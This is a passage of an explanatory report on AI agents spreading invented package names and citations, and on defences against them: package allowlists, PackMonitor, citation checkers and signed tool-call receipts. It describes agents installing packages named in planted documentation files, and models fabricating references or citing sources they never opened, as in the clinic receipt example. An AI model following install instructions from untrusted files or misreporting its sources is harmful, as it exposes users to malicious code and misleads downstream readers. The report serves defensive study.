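Even if a model invents a package name only once, the name can spread through a file that people copy. This happened with react-codeshift, a JavaScript package that did not exist until a security researcher registered it in January 2026. By then, files in 237 code repositories contained instructions for agents to run it. Checking whether the package existed would have exposed the mistake before the registration, but not afterwards. A good defence therefore also requires assessing who published a package, or limiting agents to approved packages.

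### One invention, 237 copies

Coding agents can load skill files, which are text instructions for a type of task, such as modernising old code. On 17 October 2025, somebody added 47 skill files written by a language model to the public repository wshobson/agents. At least two of them contained an instruction to run react-codeshift with npx, a command that runs an npm package, downloading it first if necessary. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen traces the invented name to this change and sees no sign that anyone reviewed the files.

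The name looks like a blend of the names of two real tools for rewriting code automatically, jscodeshift from Facebook and react-codemod from the team behind the web framework React. The commands also included file paths that resembled real ones.

Eriksen found the name by collecting npx commands from npm packages and GitHub and checking whether the packages they named existed. On 14 January 2026, when 237 repositories mentioned react-codeshift, Eriksen registered the name and published a harmless placeholder. People had kept copying the command during the previous 89 days, even though it could not have worked.

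All the copies come from the October files. About 100 are forks (copies of a repository under another account) that kept the file in its original place, and one user put it in more than 30 repositories. None of the repositories was a major one. One person translated the file into Japanese, and another replaced npx with bunx, which downloads from the same registry. People did most of the copying, although Eriksen writes of "agents teaching agents". Forking copies everything in a repository, so many of these people may never have opened the file.

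The name was invented only once, so we can't use this case to estimate how often models come up with it. But the case shows that a name invented once can be as useful to an attacker as one that models invent repeatedly, because anyone can read the name in a public skill file, and every agent that follows the file will request the same package.

### Whether agents downloaded it

The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. According to Eriksen, security scanners and servers that copy the registry download an unused new package 60–100 times on its first day and not at all after that. Eriksen concludes that the 12 later downloads came from agents following the skill files.

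That is plausible, but download counts don't show who or what downloaded the package. A developer may have run the command by hand, or a scanner may have downloaded the package late. Eriksen gives no data on the packages used for comparison, and 12 downloads are too few to show a pattern. Eriksen's employer, Aikido, also sells security tools for this kind of problem. Some later accounts say that attackers had registered react-codeshift, but Eriksen registered it first.

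Better evidence that agents behave this way came in August 2026 from the website documentation test described in the previous section (Heaton, 2026, *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*). The researcher Alon Hertz scanned 6,214 websites of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 documentation files written for agents. Of these files, 120 named packages or domains that nobody had registered, and those 120 contained 227 install commands. Hertz registered harmless packages under some of these names that reported which program had installed them. Dozens of reports came back, showing installs by the coding agents Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

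So agents do install packages on instructions in a text file, which makes Eriksen's explanation more likely. But Hertz's names may not all have been invented, because TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* mentions outdated documentation as well as hallucinated references.

### Names that models suggest repeatedly

The invented Python package name huggingface-cli, which Lanyado registered in the test described earlier, spread differently, because models kept suggesting it. The correct command installs the package huggingface_hub with an optional extra. Durnas reports in *What is Slopsquatting?* that Alibaba had copied the false command into the installation instructions of one of its public repositories. People and agents could then pick up the name there without asking a model, much as they could from the skill files.

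Researchers registered both of these names, but attackers have registered similar ones. The npm package unused-imports, which contained malware, took the name of a real package, eslint-plugin-unused-imports, and dropped the prefix. Koi's *phantomraven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* describes a campaign in which attackers used eslint-comments in place of eslint-plugin-eslint-comments. Koi says the attackers chose names that models invent, but Durnas says nobody can prove what the attackers behind unused-imports intended. People forget prefixes too, so an attacker could have chosen either name without consulting a model.

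npm refuses new names that are too similar to existing ones, according to Durnas. The rule targets typing errors, and it did not stop Eriksen from registering react-codeshift.

### Restricting the name while the model writes it

The earliest that software can step in is while the model is writing the package name. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one from a set of candidates with different probabilities. When the model starts a package name in a `pip install` command, PackMonitor removes every candidate that can't lead to a name on its list, and it lets the name end only where a listed name ends.

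Suppose a version for npm is running and the model has written "react-code". Its next token would be "shift" with a probability of 70%, "mod" with 20%, and something else with 10%. If no listed name begins with "react-codeshift", PackMonitor rules out "shift". If it also rules out half of the remaining 10%, the permitted candidates add up to 25%, and the chance of "mod" rises to 20/25, or 80%. In mathematical terms, a token v with score ℓ(v) has the probability

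e^ℓ(v) / Σ e^ℓ(u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. PackMonitor sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero.

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor on five small open models from 2023 and 2024, using a list of 706,618 PyPI names. PackMonitor reduced the share of invented packages in the models' answers from 3.3–8.4% to zero. This follows from its design, which prevents a model from finishing a name that isn't on the list. Answers took 7–28% longer with it. The researchers report a delay of 0.05–0.3 seconds per answer, but their timings show 0.58 seconds for one model, CodeLlama.

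The evaluation of PackMonitor did not measure whether the models named the right packages. The models named about as many packages as before (CodeLlama named about 50% more), so they must have written real names in place of some invented ones. This could be worse in some cases, because a real but unsuitable package, like "tabula" in the previous section, installs without an error message. The models' scores on HumanEval, a standard coding test, did not change, but HumanEval problems hardly ever require installing anything, so PackMonitor would rarely have intervened.

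Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor only on `pip install` commands in chat answers, not on agents or on files that list a project's packages. They expect it to work for npm with a different package list. PackMonitor needs access to the model's token probabilities as the model writes, so a developer who uses a commercial model over the internet would have to wait for the vendor to add it.

Its protection also depends on the age of the list. Liu and colleagues recommend refreshing the list regularly, but a refresh after an attacker has registered a name will add the attacker's package. A list never updated after 13 January 2026 would block react-codeshift, but it would also block every genuine package published since.

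### Other measures at generation time

Several other methods make models less likely to invent package names but don't prevent it entirely. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compares seven of them on eight small models, using 1,000 requests in each of four programming languages. Without any of these methods, an average of 29.7% of the packages the models recommended were invented.

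The most effective method was retrieval, which finds relevant packages in the registry and adds them to the prompt. It lowered the average rate of invented package names to 18.1%, but the gains were all in Python, Ruby and Rust. In JavaScript, the language of react-codeshift, retrieval made seven of the eight models worse, and the average rate rose by 12.7 percentage points. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer up to five times lowered the overall average to 25.6%. Always choosing the most likely next token had the same result without any extra rounds. Some of the more elaborate methods raised the rate or damaged the code, and one left 29% of a DeepSeek model's Rust programs with syntax errors.

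The study also includes a test that resembles following a faulty skill file. Each of its 4,000 prompts told a model to install and use a package whose name a model had previously invented. Without a defence, 47–93% of the packages in the answers were invented, depending on the model and programming language. In JavaScript, even the best defence for each model still left 31–72% invented.

Raj and Sahu found that Llama 3.1 8B seldom accepted a false name from the prompt, but they tried only ten prompts with false names. In the larger test, 71% of the Python packages the same model named were invented. Larger models may be harder to mislead, although Hertz found that well-known commercial agents also follow installation instructions in a file.

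### Looking the name up

A lookup checks whether the registry currently has a package of that name. The registry had no package called react-codeshift until 14 January 2026, and it has had one ever since. The name and the skill files did not change that day. If an attacker had registered the package, the lookup would also have found it, and a developer might have taken that as a reason to trust it.

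Looking up a package name just before installation adds very little, because npx fails anyway if the package doesn't exist. The lookup is more useful when someone writes or publishes a file, because they can correct the name before other people copy it.

Looking up package names takes few resources, but the program has to extract the right names first. Raj and Sahu's detector originally treated ordinary words such as "github" as packages and rejected correct import names such as "cv2". With these faults, it still flagged 79% of a model's answers after the permitted retries. Better extraction and a table matching 24 import names to their packages reduced this to about 30%, though on a larger set of prompts.

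The detector uses the table only when the registry has no package of the given name. If it always translated "cv2" into "opencv-python", an attacker could register a package called cv2, and the detector would approve it because opencv-python is genuine.

### Judging the package by its record

Even if a package exists, a checker can look at who published it, when, and how much information they provided. Raj and Sahu's detector combines a lookup with a classifier that judges each existing package by ten features. Of their 300 prompts, 186 produced acceptable code at the first attempt, 28 after a retry and 14 with the larger Llama model, for a total of 228 (76%). The remaining 72 would end with a warning not to install.

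Two of the ten features, the number of maintainers and a link to GitHub, account for 82% of the classifier's decisions. A one-line rule that flags any package with no maintainers and no GitHub link did as well as the classifier, scoring 0.99 to the classifier's 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses.

These scores probably overstate how well either would work against an attacker. An unregistered name has no maintainers and no link, so for such names the rule does no more than a lookup. For existing packages, Raj and Sahu say that PyPI's public data practically always give the number of maintainers as zero. If so, the rule only flags packages without a GitHub link, which an attacker can add in a minute. Raj and Sahu did not test the rule against packages with forged details, and they expect it to flag genuine new packages for months.

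*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* describes a detector that estimates the probability that a package is hallucinated, instead of giving a yes or no. It looks for packages registered in the last 180 days and assigns 0.40 if there has been only one release, 0.30 if the author field is empty, and 0.25 if the description is missing or a single word. If several apply, it uses the highest. The researchers chose these numbers by judgement, and the detector is meant to adjust them as people confirm or reject its warnings. The 0.30, for example, counts as three correct warnings out of ten, so 20 false alarms in a row would lower it to 3/30, or 0.10 (the paper gives 0.13).

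The researchers tried this on 1,734 pieces of code from six models. The age and author rules added ten warnings to the 225 from the lookup. All ten concerned two young packages, pyzenith and chartcraft, which the prompts had mentioned by name and which may well be legitimate. Each warning had a probability of 0.30, so a system that blocks at 0.5 would have let both packages through, while one that sends anything above 0.2 to a person would have added only ten cases to review. The test can't show how many malicious packages the rules would catch, because it included none known to be malicious.

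An attacker can also wait, because all three rules stop applying 180 days after a package is registered. By mid-July, they would no longer have covered a package registered on 14 January. Download counts don't help either. Durnas reports that unused-imports still had 233 downloads a week in early February. Some malicious packages fetch their malicious code from another server during installation, so a scan of the package may find nothing.

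### Approved lists, fixed versions and permission

An organisation can avoid most of these judgements by allowing only packages that somebody has already approved. An invented name is then blocked even if a package with that name exists, because nobody has approved it. However, a person has to examine each new package, and developers have to wait. PackMonitor can use an approved list in place of the full registry, which would stop the model from writing unapproved names as well as stopping the installer from fetching them. None of these studies measured how much work an approved list takes.

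Many projects also keep a file that sets the exact version of every package they use. This protects them if someone adds malware to a later version of a package they trust. But it doesn't stop an agent from adding a package for the first time, and npx is designed to fetch packages that the project doesn't have.

The last safeguard is npx's confirmation prompt before it installs anything, but Eriksen expects agents, and most people, to say yes. Durnas recommends treating installation by an agent as a privileged operation that requires a person's approval. That person would still need to check the publisher, because a name like react-codeshift looks reasonable.

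### Reviewing skill files as code

Eriksen's main advice is to review skill files as carefully as program code, since agents run the commands in them. Reading 47 files closely is a lot of work, but a program can extract the install commands and look up each package, as Eriksen's search did. The reviewer can then focus on who publishes the packages that exist.

The review needs to happen before people copy the file, because a correction to the original doesn't automatically reach forks, translations, or copies in other repositories. The owners of the 237 repositories would each have to update or edit their own version.

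Reviewing a skill file once isn't enough if it can change afterwards. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports on attackers who cloned skills and only later added code that steals credentials. An approval should apply to one version of the file, and the agent should load that version until someone has reviewed the next.

### What would have stopped react-codeshift

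The table shows each defence applied to the skill files as they stood in January 2026, assuming that the tools built for Python also work for npm and npx.

| Defence | While the name was unregistered | If an attacker had registered it |
|---|---|---|
| PackMonitor with a current list | Stops the model from writing the name | Allows it |
| PackMonitor with an approved list | Stops the model from writing the name | Stops it |
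| Retrieval or self-review | Might avoid the name | Might avoid it |
| Lookup | Finds the error | Finds nothing wrong |
| Age and publisher check | No record to judge | Likely to warn at first, but may not block |
| Approved list at installation | Blocks the package | Blocks it |
| Fixed versions alone | No effect | No effect |
| Review of the skill file | Finds the error if it includes a lookup | Depends on a check of the publisher |

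Of these measures, only an approved list reliably blocks the installation in both situations, and organisations that let agents install packages unattended have good reason to accept the extra work. For people who publish skill files, a lookup is much less work. A lookup on 17 October 2025 would have found the invented name before any copies existed.

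## Checking that a reference exists and matches its record

An agent learns more from looking up a paper than from looking up a software package. When another agent passes it a reference, it can often find out within seconds whether the cited work exists. But simple checks miss references that resolve but name the wrong authors, and most checkers also flag some genuine references. When fabrications are rare, even a good checker can be wrong about nearly all the references it flags.

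### A procedure in five steps

The agent extracts the identifier, resolves it, compares the record with the citation, opens the source, and compares the source with the claim.

| Step | What passing it shows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the identifier | There is something to look up | Nothing may exist under that identifier |
| Resolve it | Some object has this identifier | It may be a different work |
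| Compare title, authors and year with the record | The work exists and the citation describes it correctly | The work may not support the claim |
| Open the source | The agent can read the text | The agent may have only an abstract or a paywall page |
| Compare the source with the claim | The source supports the claim | The source may be mistaken, and the upstream agent may never have opened it |

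Mistakes in extracting DOIs cause many false alarms. The first version of İlter's audit of survey papers read references from PDF files, where the spaces between words often get lost. Its search pattern ran past the end of a DOI and included the text that followed, such as "URL" and a web address. The result didn't resolve, so the program recorded the DOI as invented. Agents that provide the DOI in a separate field avoid this problem.

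Some genuine identifiers never resolve. The computing society ACM displays identifiers that begin with 10.5555 and look like DOIs but aren't registered. The invented DOI in the clinic's pipeline also begins with 10.5555, so a failed lookup wouldn't prove that the trial is fictitious. The agent would need to search for the title as well. Many references have no DOI. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a set of 2,526 references for testing citation checkers, and only 46% of the genuine ones have a DOI. A program that only resolves DOIs caught 22% of the false references.

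A lookup can also fail because a server is down or refuses automated requests. İlter's newer audit therefore records "not found" only if every lookup finished, and "not checked" otherwise. An agent should also keep the two results separate, because a timeout is not evidence against a reference.

Title comparison has to allow for small differences, since citations drop subtitles and change punctuation. İlter scores two titles by how many single-character changes would turn one into the other. A similarity of at least 85% counts as a match, and 50–85% counts as a partial match. Every word of five or more letters, apart from common ones, must also have a close counterpart in the other title, because two long titles that differ only in the name of a disease could easily pass 85%. For arXiv papers, the program compares the titles of both the first and latest versions, because authors sometimes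 rename a paper.

### Two entries from a real reference list

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a way to detect hallucinations by AI agents. The reference list in its March 2026 version has two entries that fail at different steps of checking.

One entry is for *AgentHarm*, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. The arXiv number resolves and the title matches. The entry lists Yangjun Ruan, Honghua Dong, Andrew Wang and Silviu Pinto as the first authors, but none of them wrote the paper. It is by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), and the closest match among its 14 authors is a Justin Wang. An agent that stops after comparing titles would accept this entry. The paper does support the claim Basu cites it for, that it tests susceptibility to harmful instructions, since it contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks. The agent can therefore keep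 the reference and copy the correct authors from the record.

The other entry is titled "SVIP: Learned inspector for detecting tampering in LLM outputs" and names Yichen Sun and Pengfei Li. The real paper is *SVIP: Towards Verifiable Inference of Open-source Large Language Models*, by Yifan Sun, Yuhang Li and three others. The entry's arXiv number is also wrong. A program that compared only the first two surnames would find a match, so it has to compare given names too. The entry gives the year as 2025 and the latest version is from February 2026, but the year is little help because authors often revise preprints and a one-year gap is normal.

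This entry also fails the last step. Basu describes SVIP as a model trained to detect tampering and hallucination, but *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for people who rent computing power from strangers to check that the provider hasn't secretly run a smaller, cheaper model than they asked for. The provider has to return some of the model's internal values along with the answer, and a separate program tests whether those values came from the right model, so a false answer from the right model would pass.

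The mistake also affects Basu's comparison of the proposed system with an "SVIP-style" classifier. That classifier caught 68% of hallucinations by examining features of the response, such as how many claims it makes. SVIP doesn't work this way, so the 68% isn't evidence about SVIP. Neither entry shows how the errors arose, and people make such mistakes without AI.

### Letting an agent check its own links

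Rao and colleagues released a small program called urlhealth that an agent can call to test a web address. It sorts addresses into four classes:

- LIVE: the server returns a page normally.
- DEAD: the server answers "not found" (error 404), but the Wayback Machine has a copy.
- LIKELY_HALLUCINATED: the server answers "not found" and the archive has no copy.
- UNKNOWN: anything else, such as a blocked request or a lost connection.

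This is more cautious than the researchers' own survey of invented URLs, which counted most other error codes as failures.

Three models received 435 questions from ExpertQA and could test and replace their links before finishing their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could use the link checker while searching and writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to write its answer first and check the links in a separate turn, because Google's interface didn't allow search and the link checker at the same time.

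| Model | Non-resolving before | Non-resolving after | Dead or likely hallucinated, from the detailed counts | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 20.2% |

The "after" rates don't agree with the detailed counts, though they should. For GPT-5.1, the reported 0.6% equals the share of DEAD links alone and leaves out the 1.8% that were probably hallucinated. The detailed counts cover all the URLs a model proposed, so they may include some that it later dropped. That could make a detailed count higher than the reported rate, but Claude's is lower. All the rates are still well below their initial levels.

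Some of the bad links may have disappeared because the models chose fewer pages, rather than because of urlhealth. The "before" URLs appear to come from the lists of pages that each model's search returned, and a model doesn't cite every page it finds. GPT-5.1 had 46 URLs per question in the full ExpertQA run without the tool and 11 with it. A fairer comparison would have given the models the same instructions without the tool.

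Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links from the earlier run in a real browser. Of these, 32% showed a normal page, 57% led to a paywall or another block, and 11% were dead. If 11% of GPT-5.1's unknown links were also dead, they would make up another 2.2% of all its links, more than three times the reported 0.6%.

A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, called urlhealth but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 48 hallucinated URLs remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were not live. Ordinary software could prevent this by removing flagged links directly instead of asking the model to remove them.

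Even a perfect score on this test would cover only the second step of the procedure. Onweller and colleagues found that a working link often leads to a page that doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

### Two checkers for scholarly references

Scholarly references need a fuller comparison. *CiteAudit* describes a checker with four stages:

1. A model reads each reference from the PDF and splits it into fields.
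2. A program searches a store of references that the system has already verified, and accepts any that is similar enough.
3. If none is, the system searches the web, and a model compares the results with the citation.
4. If that fails, the system looks for the official record on sites such as Google Scholar, and the model compares again.

The second stage may be a weak point. It turns each reference into a list of numbers and accepts a similarity above 0.92. A reference with one invented co-author might be similar enough to the genuine one to pass without further checks.

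In the later stages, the model checks whether five fields (title, authors, identifier, venue and year) are consistent with the record. It scores each field 1 if it is consistent and 0 if it isn't, then multiplies the scores, so a single 0 makes the whole reference "fake". This catches corrupted references, but it also raises the rate of false alarms. If each comparison wrongly failed 1% of the time, independently of the others, the checker would flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of correct references.

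*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a similar system called CiteTracer. It looks first in a store of known papers, then follows any link in the citation, then queries eight scholarly sources at once, and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as it finds enough evidence that the reference is real. Fixed rules compare the fields, and a model handles differences the rules can't settle, such as an abbreviated conference name.

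CiteTracer labels each reference "real", "potential" or "hallucinated". "Potential" is for cases that a person should check, such as an author cited as "Kate" but recorded as "Katherine", or a page number that no database lists. The three verdicts are divided into 12 codes, which identify whether the fault is in the title, the year or another field. CiteTracer uses separate model prompts for the three kinds of case. When the researchers replaced them with one general prompt, the score for recognising "potential" cases, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100.

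The table shows both systems' results. The synthetic tests consist of genuine references and altered copies of genuine ones. BibTeX is a file format that labels each field, so the systems have little to extract.

| System and test | False references caught | Genuine references called false |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit, synthetic | 2,428 of 2,500 (97.1%) | 136 of 3,586 (3.8%) |
| CiteAudit, real-world | 444 of 467 (95.1%) | 149 of 2,889 (5.2%) |
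| CiteTracer, synthetic, BibTeX | 1,154 of 1,156 (99.8%) | 34 of 1,023 (3.3%) |
| CiteTracer, synthetic, PDF | 1,130 of 1,132 (99.8%) | 69 of 1,015 (6.8%) |
| CiteTracer, real-world | 929 of 957 (97.1%) | Not tested |

CiteAudit's overall accuracy was 96.6% on the synthetic references and 94.9% on the real ones. CiteTracer gave the right verdict for 97.6% of the synthetic BibTeX references and identified the right fault for 97.1%. It classed another 24 of the 1,023 genuine BibTeX references as "potential", so a person would have had to check 58 genuine references in all.

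CiteTracer's real-world test can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate, because it contains only references that conference organisers had already rejected as fabricated. These were probably also easier to catch than the synthetic fabrications, which each have one altered field. The real-world fabrications that CiteTracer caught had 2.24 kinds of error on average.

Synthetic tests can badly understate false alarms. In *CiteAudit*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the synthetic set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world set, or 48%. GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72% of the fakes in both sets, and *CiteAudit* argues from this that the synthetic set is realistic. But GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose from 17% on the synthetic set to 47% on the real-world set, so the two sets are alike only in their fakes.

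### Why checkers flag genuine references

Results from independent tests are worse. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five open tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 71 genuine and 33 faulty. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the genuine references. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, at 20, but missed 15 faulty references. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, and the test did not include CiteAudit or CiteTracer, but every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the genuine references, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

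The format of the input explains some of the variation. In that test, a tool called Hallucinator worked from PDFs and flagged 28 of the 71 good references (39%). In the tests by Li and colleagues, it flagged 17% of the genuine references it got from PDFs but only 3% of those in BibTeX. They also found that a parser with fixed rules extracted the authors correctly in 85.6% of references, and that having a model reread the text raised this to 98.2%.

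Giving a model access to databases can increase false alarms. When Kim and colleagues asked 12 models to judge references without any tools, the models wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of the genuine ones. When GPT-5.1 could search three databases, it caught 96.7% of the false references, up from 83.7%, but it wrongly flagged 47.8% of the genuine ones, up from 41.1%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one search returned nothing, although no single database covers every publication.

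Having an ordinary program handle the clear cases and pass only the uncertain ones to a model worked much better. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this method caught 99% of the false references and flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. Kim and colleagues had developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit and leave it out of their ranking.

The results also depend on what counts as a hallucinated reference. If a real paper is cited with the wrong conference, a strict checker flags it and a lenient one accepts it. Which checker is right depends on whether that mistake counts as a hallucination or only an inaccuracy. Kim and colleagues found that changing the definition changed which checker ranked first.

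### An audit in which none of the flags was right

In January 2026, the first version of İlter's audit reported that 939 of 5,514 citations in recent survey papers, or 17%, led nowhere. In November, İlter published a second version that traced each of the 939 back to the authors' own source files. The program had flagged:

- 652 references to real works, which a lookup now confirmed
- 208 pieces of text that matched no reference, probably fragments of tables and captions
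- 42 references that had a faulty identifier, pointed to something like a web page or software, or could not be checked
- 37 references that needed a check by hand

None of them was fabricated. The first version had also failed to extract any citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those 16 contained nine of the 13 fabricated references that İlter eventually found.

The new audit is much better, but its automated part was still poor at identifying fabrications. It put 49 references in the two suspicious categories, "not found" and "identifier mismatch", and only five of these were fabricated. The other eight fabrications had titles close enough to a real paper's to count as partial matches. İlter found them by going through 326 doubtful references with an AI assistant's help. One of the eight cited the well-known paper Self-Refine with the correct arXiv number, but with invented authors and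 "with GPT-4" added to the title.

Nine of the 13 fabrications combined invented details with details from real papers, and automatically comparing authors flagged only two of these nine. For five others, the search didn't find the real paper because the title had been altered, so there was no author list to compare.

The count of 13 may also be too low, because the program compared authors only for references that failed a title check. It accepted 93% of the references because an identifier or a search led to a matching title. Basu's AgentHarm entry, with its correct title and number, would have passed. Anyone who adopts this procedure should compare authors for every reference.

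Flags are far more reliable when the references come straight from a model's memory. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports a recheck of 75 references that its software had classed as hallucinated. A model with web search found that eight were real, so about 89% of the flags were correct. The software wasn't necessarily more accurate than İlter's, because the models in that study invented 11–57% of their references, so there were many more fabrications to find.

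### How rarity affects the flags

Suppose a list of 1,000 references contains 40 fabricated ones, and a checker catches 90% of fabrications and wrongly flags 2% of genuine references. It would flag 36 fabrications and about 19 of the 960 genuine references, so 36 of its 55 flags, or about 65%, would be correct.

In general, if p is the share of references that are fabricated, d the share of fabrications the checker catches, and f the share of genuine references it flags, then the share of flags that are right is

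dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

When p is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so almost every flag is wrong. The table applies the formula to several rates from earlier sections, using the checker from the example in one column and CiteAudit's results on real-world references (d = 95.1%, f = 5.2%) in the other.

| Share of references fabricated | Flags that are right, example checker | Flags that are right, CiteAudit |
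|---|---|---|
| 10% (near the rate for URLs from Google's 2025 research agent) | 83% | 67% |
| 4% (the example) | 65% | 43% |
| 1.91% (SSRN, Zhao and colleagues) | 47% | 26% |
| 0.27% (PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues) | 11% | 5% |
| 0.0042% (PubMed Central, *Lancet* audit) | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The last row is based on the 4,046 fabricated references that Topaz's team found among about 97.1 million, or roughly four in 100,000. At that rate, the example checker would find about four fabrications in 100,000 references and raise 2,000 false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag no more than one genuine reference in 27,000, while the best system in *CiteAudit*'s real-world test flagged one in 19.

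The *Lancet* rate is probably far too low for complete reference lists, but either checker would be wrong more often than right at every rate researchers have estimated for published papers.

Topaz's team nevertheless put the precision of its system at 91%, which means that it wrongly flagged fewer than one in 250,000 genuine references. It achieved this by flagging a reference only if its record was mismatched and its title was missing from the databases. According to Badalova and Mayr, further filters and a check by hand followed. The system would therefore not count an entry like the one for AgentHarm as fabricated, because the title exists.

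A second check doesn't have to be that elaborate, but it should use different sources from the first. If the example checker's 55 flags went to a second checker with the same error rates and independent mistakes, the second checker would also flag about 32 of the 36 fabrications but hardly any of the 19 false alarms. Two checkers that search the same databases would share many mistakes, because both would fail to find the same obscure theses and workshop papers.

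In İlter's audit, two of the 50 papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications. About 2% of the references in those two papers were fabricated, compared with about 0.02% in the rest. Once a checker has confirmed one fabrication in a document, the other flags in that document deserve much more weight, and the whole reference list is worth checking.

### What to do with a flag

A mistaken flag can seriously harm someone. ICLR, a leading AI conference, rejected submissions to its 2026 meeting that had confirmed hallucinated references. Kim and colleagues note that ICLR reported a significant false-positive rate for its automated checker. An editor should look at the evidence for each flag before accusing anyone.

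An agent deciding whether to use a source can be stricter, since a false alarm usually means losing only one genuine reference. It can correct a corrupted reference from the record, and should replace or drop one that a completed search doesn't find. After correcting a reference, it still needs to open the source, because a citation with wrong details may also misdescribe the content, as in the SVIP example. If a lookup fails or the site blocks it, the agent should try again later or mark the reference as unchecked.

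The agent should also tell the next agent exactly which steps it completed. A note such as "DOI resolves, title and authors match, source not opened" is far more informative than "verified", which Jiao and colleagues' experiment suggests the next agent would probably believe whether or not it was true.

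## Signed records that show which sources an agent opened

A lookup can show that a paper exists, but not whether the agent that cited it opened it. To check that, the next agent needs a record of the first agent's tool calls. If ordinary software makes and signs this record, the model can't fake it. Several systems from 2026 produce such signed records, usually called receipts, which can expose a citation to a page the agent never fetched. Receipts can't show that the page is accurate or supports the claim. The systems' developers tested them mainly on claims about emails, files and other tool results, and none of the tests followed a reference from one agent to the next.

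### Hashes, shared keys and public keys

Receipts rely on hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The usual one, SHA-256, gives 64 characters whether the text is a DOI or a whole book. The same text always gives the same hash, but swapping two digits of a DOI gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash, so a program can keep the hash of a web page and later test whether a copy is identical.

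A hash alone doesn't protect a record, because anyone who changes the text can compute a new hash to go with it. A signature prevents this by adding a secret key. HMAC, the simplest kind, joins the key to the message, hashes the result, then joins the key to that hash and hashes again:

HMAC(K, m) = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ m))

Here m is the message, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and K₁ and K₂ are strings derived from the key K. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and compares the results. If they differ, somebody has changed the message or used another key.

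The receiver needs the key to do this, and anyone with the key can also sign. Suppose an outside company runs the clinic's search agent and the clinic runs the analyst. If they share an HMAC key, either could have made any given receipt, so the receipts would prove nothing to a third party in a dispute over who invented the trial. Public-key signatures avoid this. The company signs with a private key that it never shares, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key that can't produce signatures. Agents with different owners need public-key signatures, but HMAC is enough if one organisation runs both the signing and the checking software.

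The receiver also has to know whose public key it is, since a forger could send their own key along with a forged message. The prototype in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) takes the key from a registry that the receiver already trusts and checks that nobody has revoked the key. It then hashes the exact bytes it received and compares the result with the signed hash. Each record also contains a random number, so the receiver can reject an old record presented as new.

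### From the tool call to the downstream check

Suppose the clinic's search agent tries to open the trial it is about to cite, with the DOI 10.5555/hsr.2021.0482. With receipts, the following would happen:

1. The model asks to fetch that DOI. The runtime, which is the ordinary program that carries out the model's tool calls, makes the request and gets the answer "not found".
2. The runtime writes a receipt with the number of the call (17), the name of the tool, the DOI, the outcome, the time and a hash of the returned page. It signs the receipt with a key that the model never sees.
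3. The model gets the error message and the number 17. It nevertheless writes that reminders cut missed appointments by 31%, and cites the DOI and call 17.
4. Before the analyst starts work, a program checks the signature, confirms that the DOI in the citation is the one in the receipt, and reads the outcome. Because the fetch failed, the program rejects the citation, and the analyst never calculates the 620 appointments.

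If the model had cited the trial without trying to open it, there would be no receipt for that DOI. A made-up call number would match nothing in the runtime's records, and a number copied from another successful call would lead to a receipt with a different DOI. A program can make all these comparisons without a model's judgment.

Receipts can also show whether an agent opened a page or saw it only as a search snippet. The models tested by Singha Roy and colleagues opened only a minority of the documents they cited, so receipts would have shown a fetch for that minority and at most a search for the rest. Alicia, the personal agent that copied a citation from its own summary, would have had a receipt for the summary but none for the note on Damasio's book.

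### How NabaOS sorts and checks claims

Basu describes a system of this kind, NabaOS, in the March 2026 paper whose reference list contains the errors described in the previous section. Each NabaOS receipt contains:

- the call's ID and the tool's name
- hashes of the input and the raw output
- the number of results
- facts that software extracted from the output, such as senders or prices
- the time and duration of the call
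- an HMAC signature

The model sees the tool's output and the call's ID, but not the key.

NabaOS also has the model label every claim in its answer as one of six kinds. Basu adapted the kinds from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which studied how people come to know things. The table applies them to the clinic.

| Kind of claim | Example | What NabaOS checks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | "The search returned 12 trials" | The number or fact matches the receipt |
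| Inference | "Interest in reminders seems to be growing" | The premises are in the receipt |
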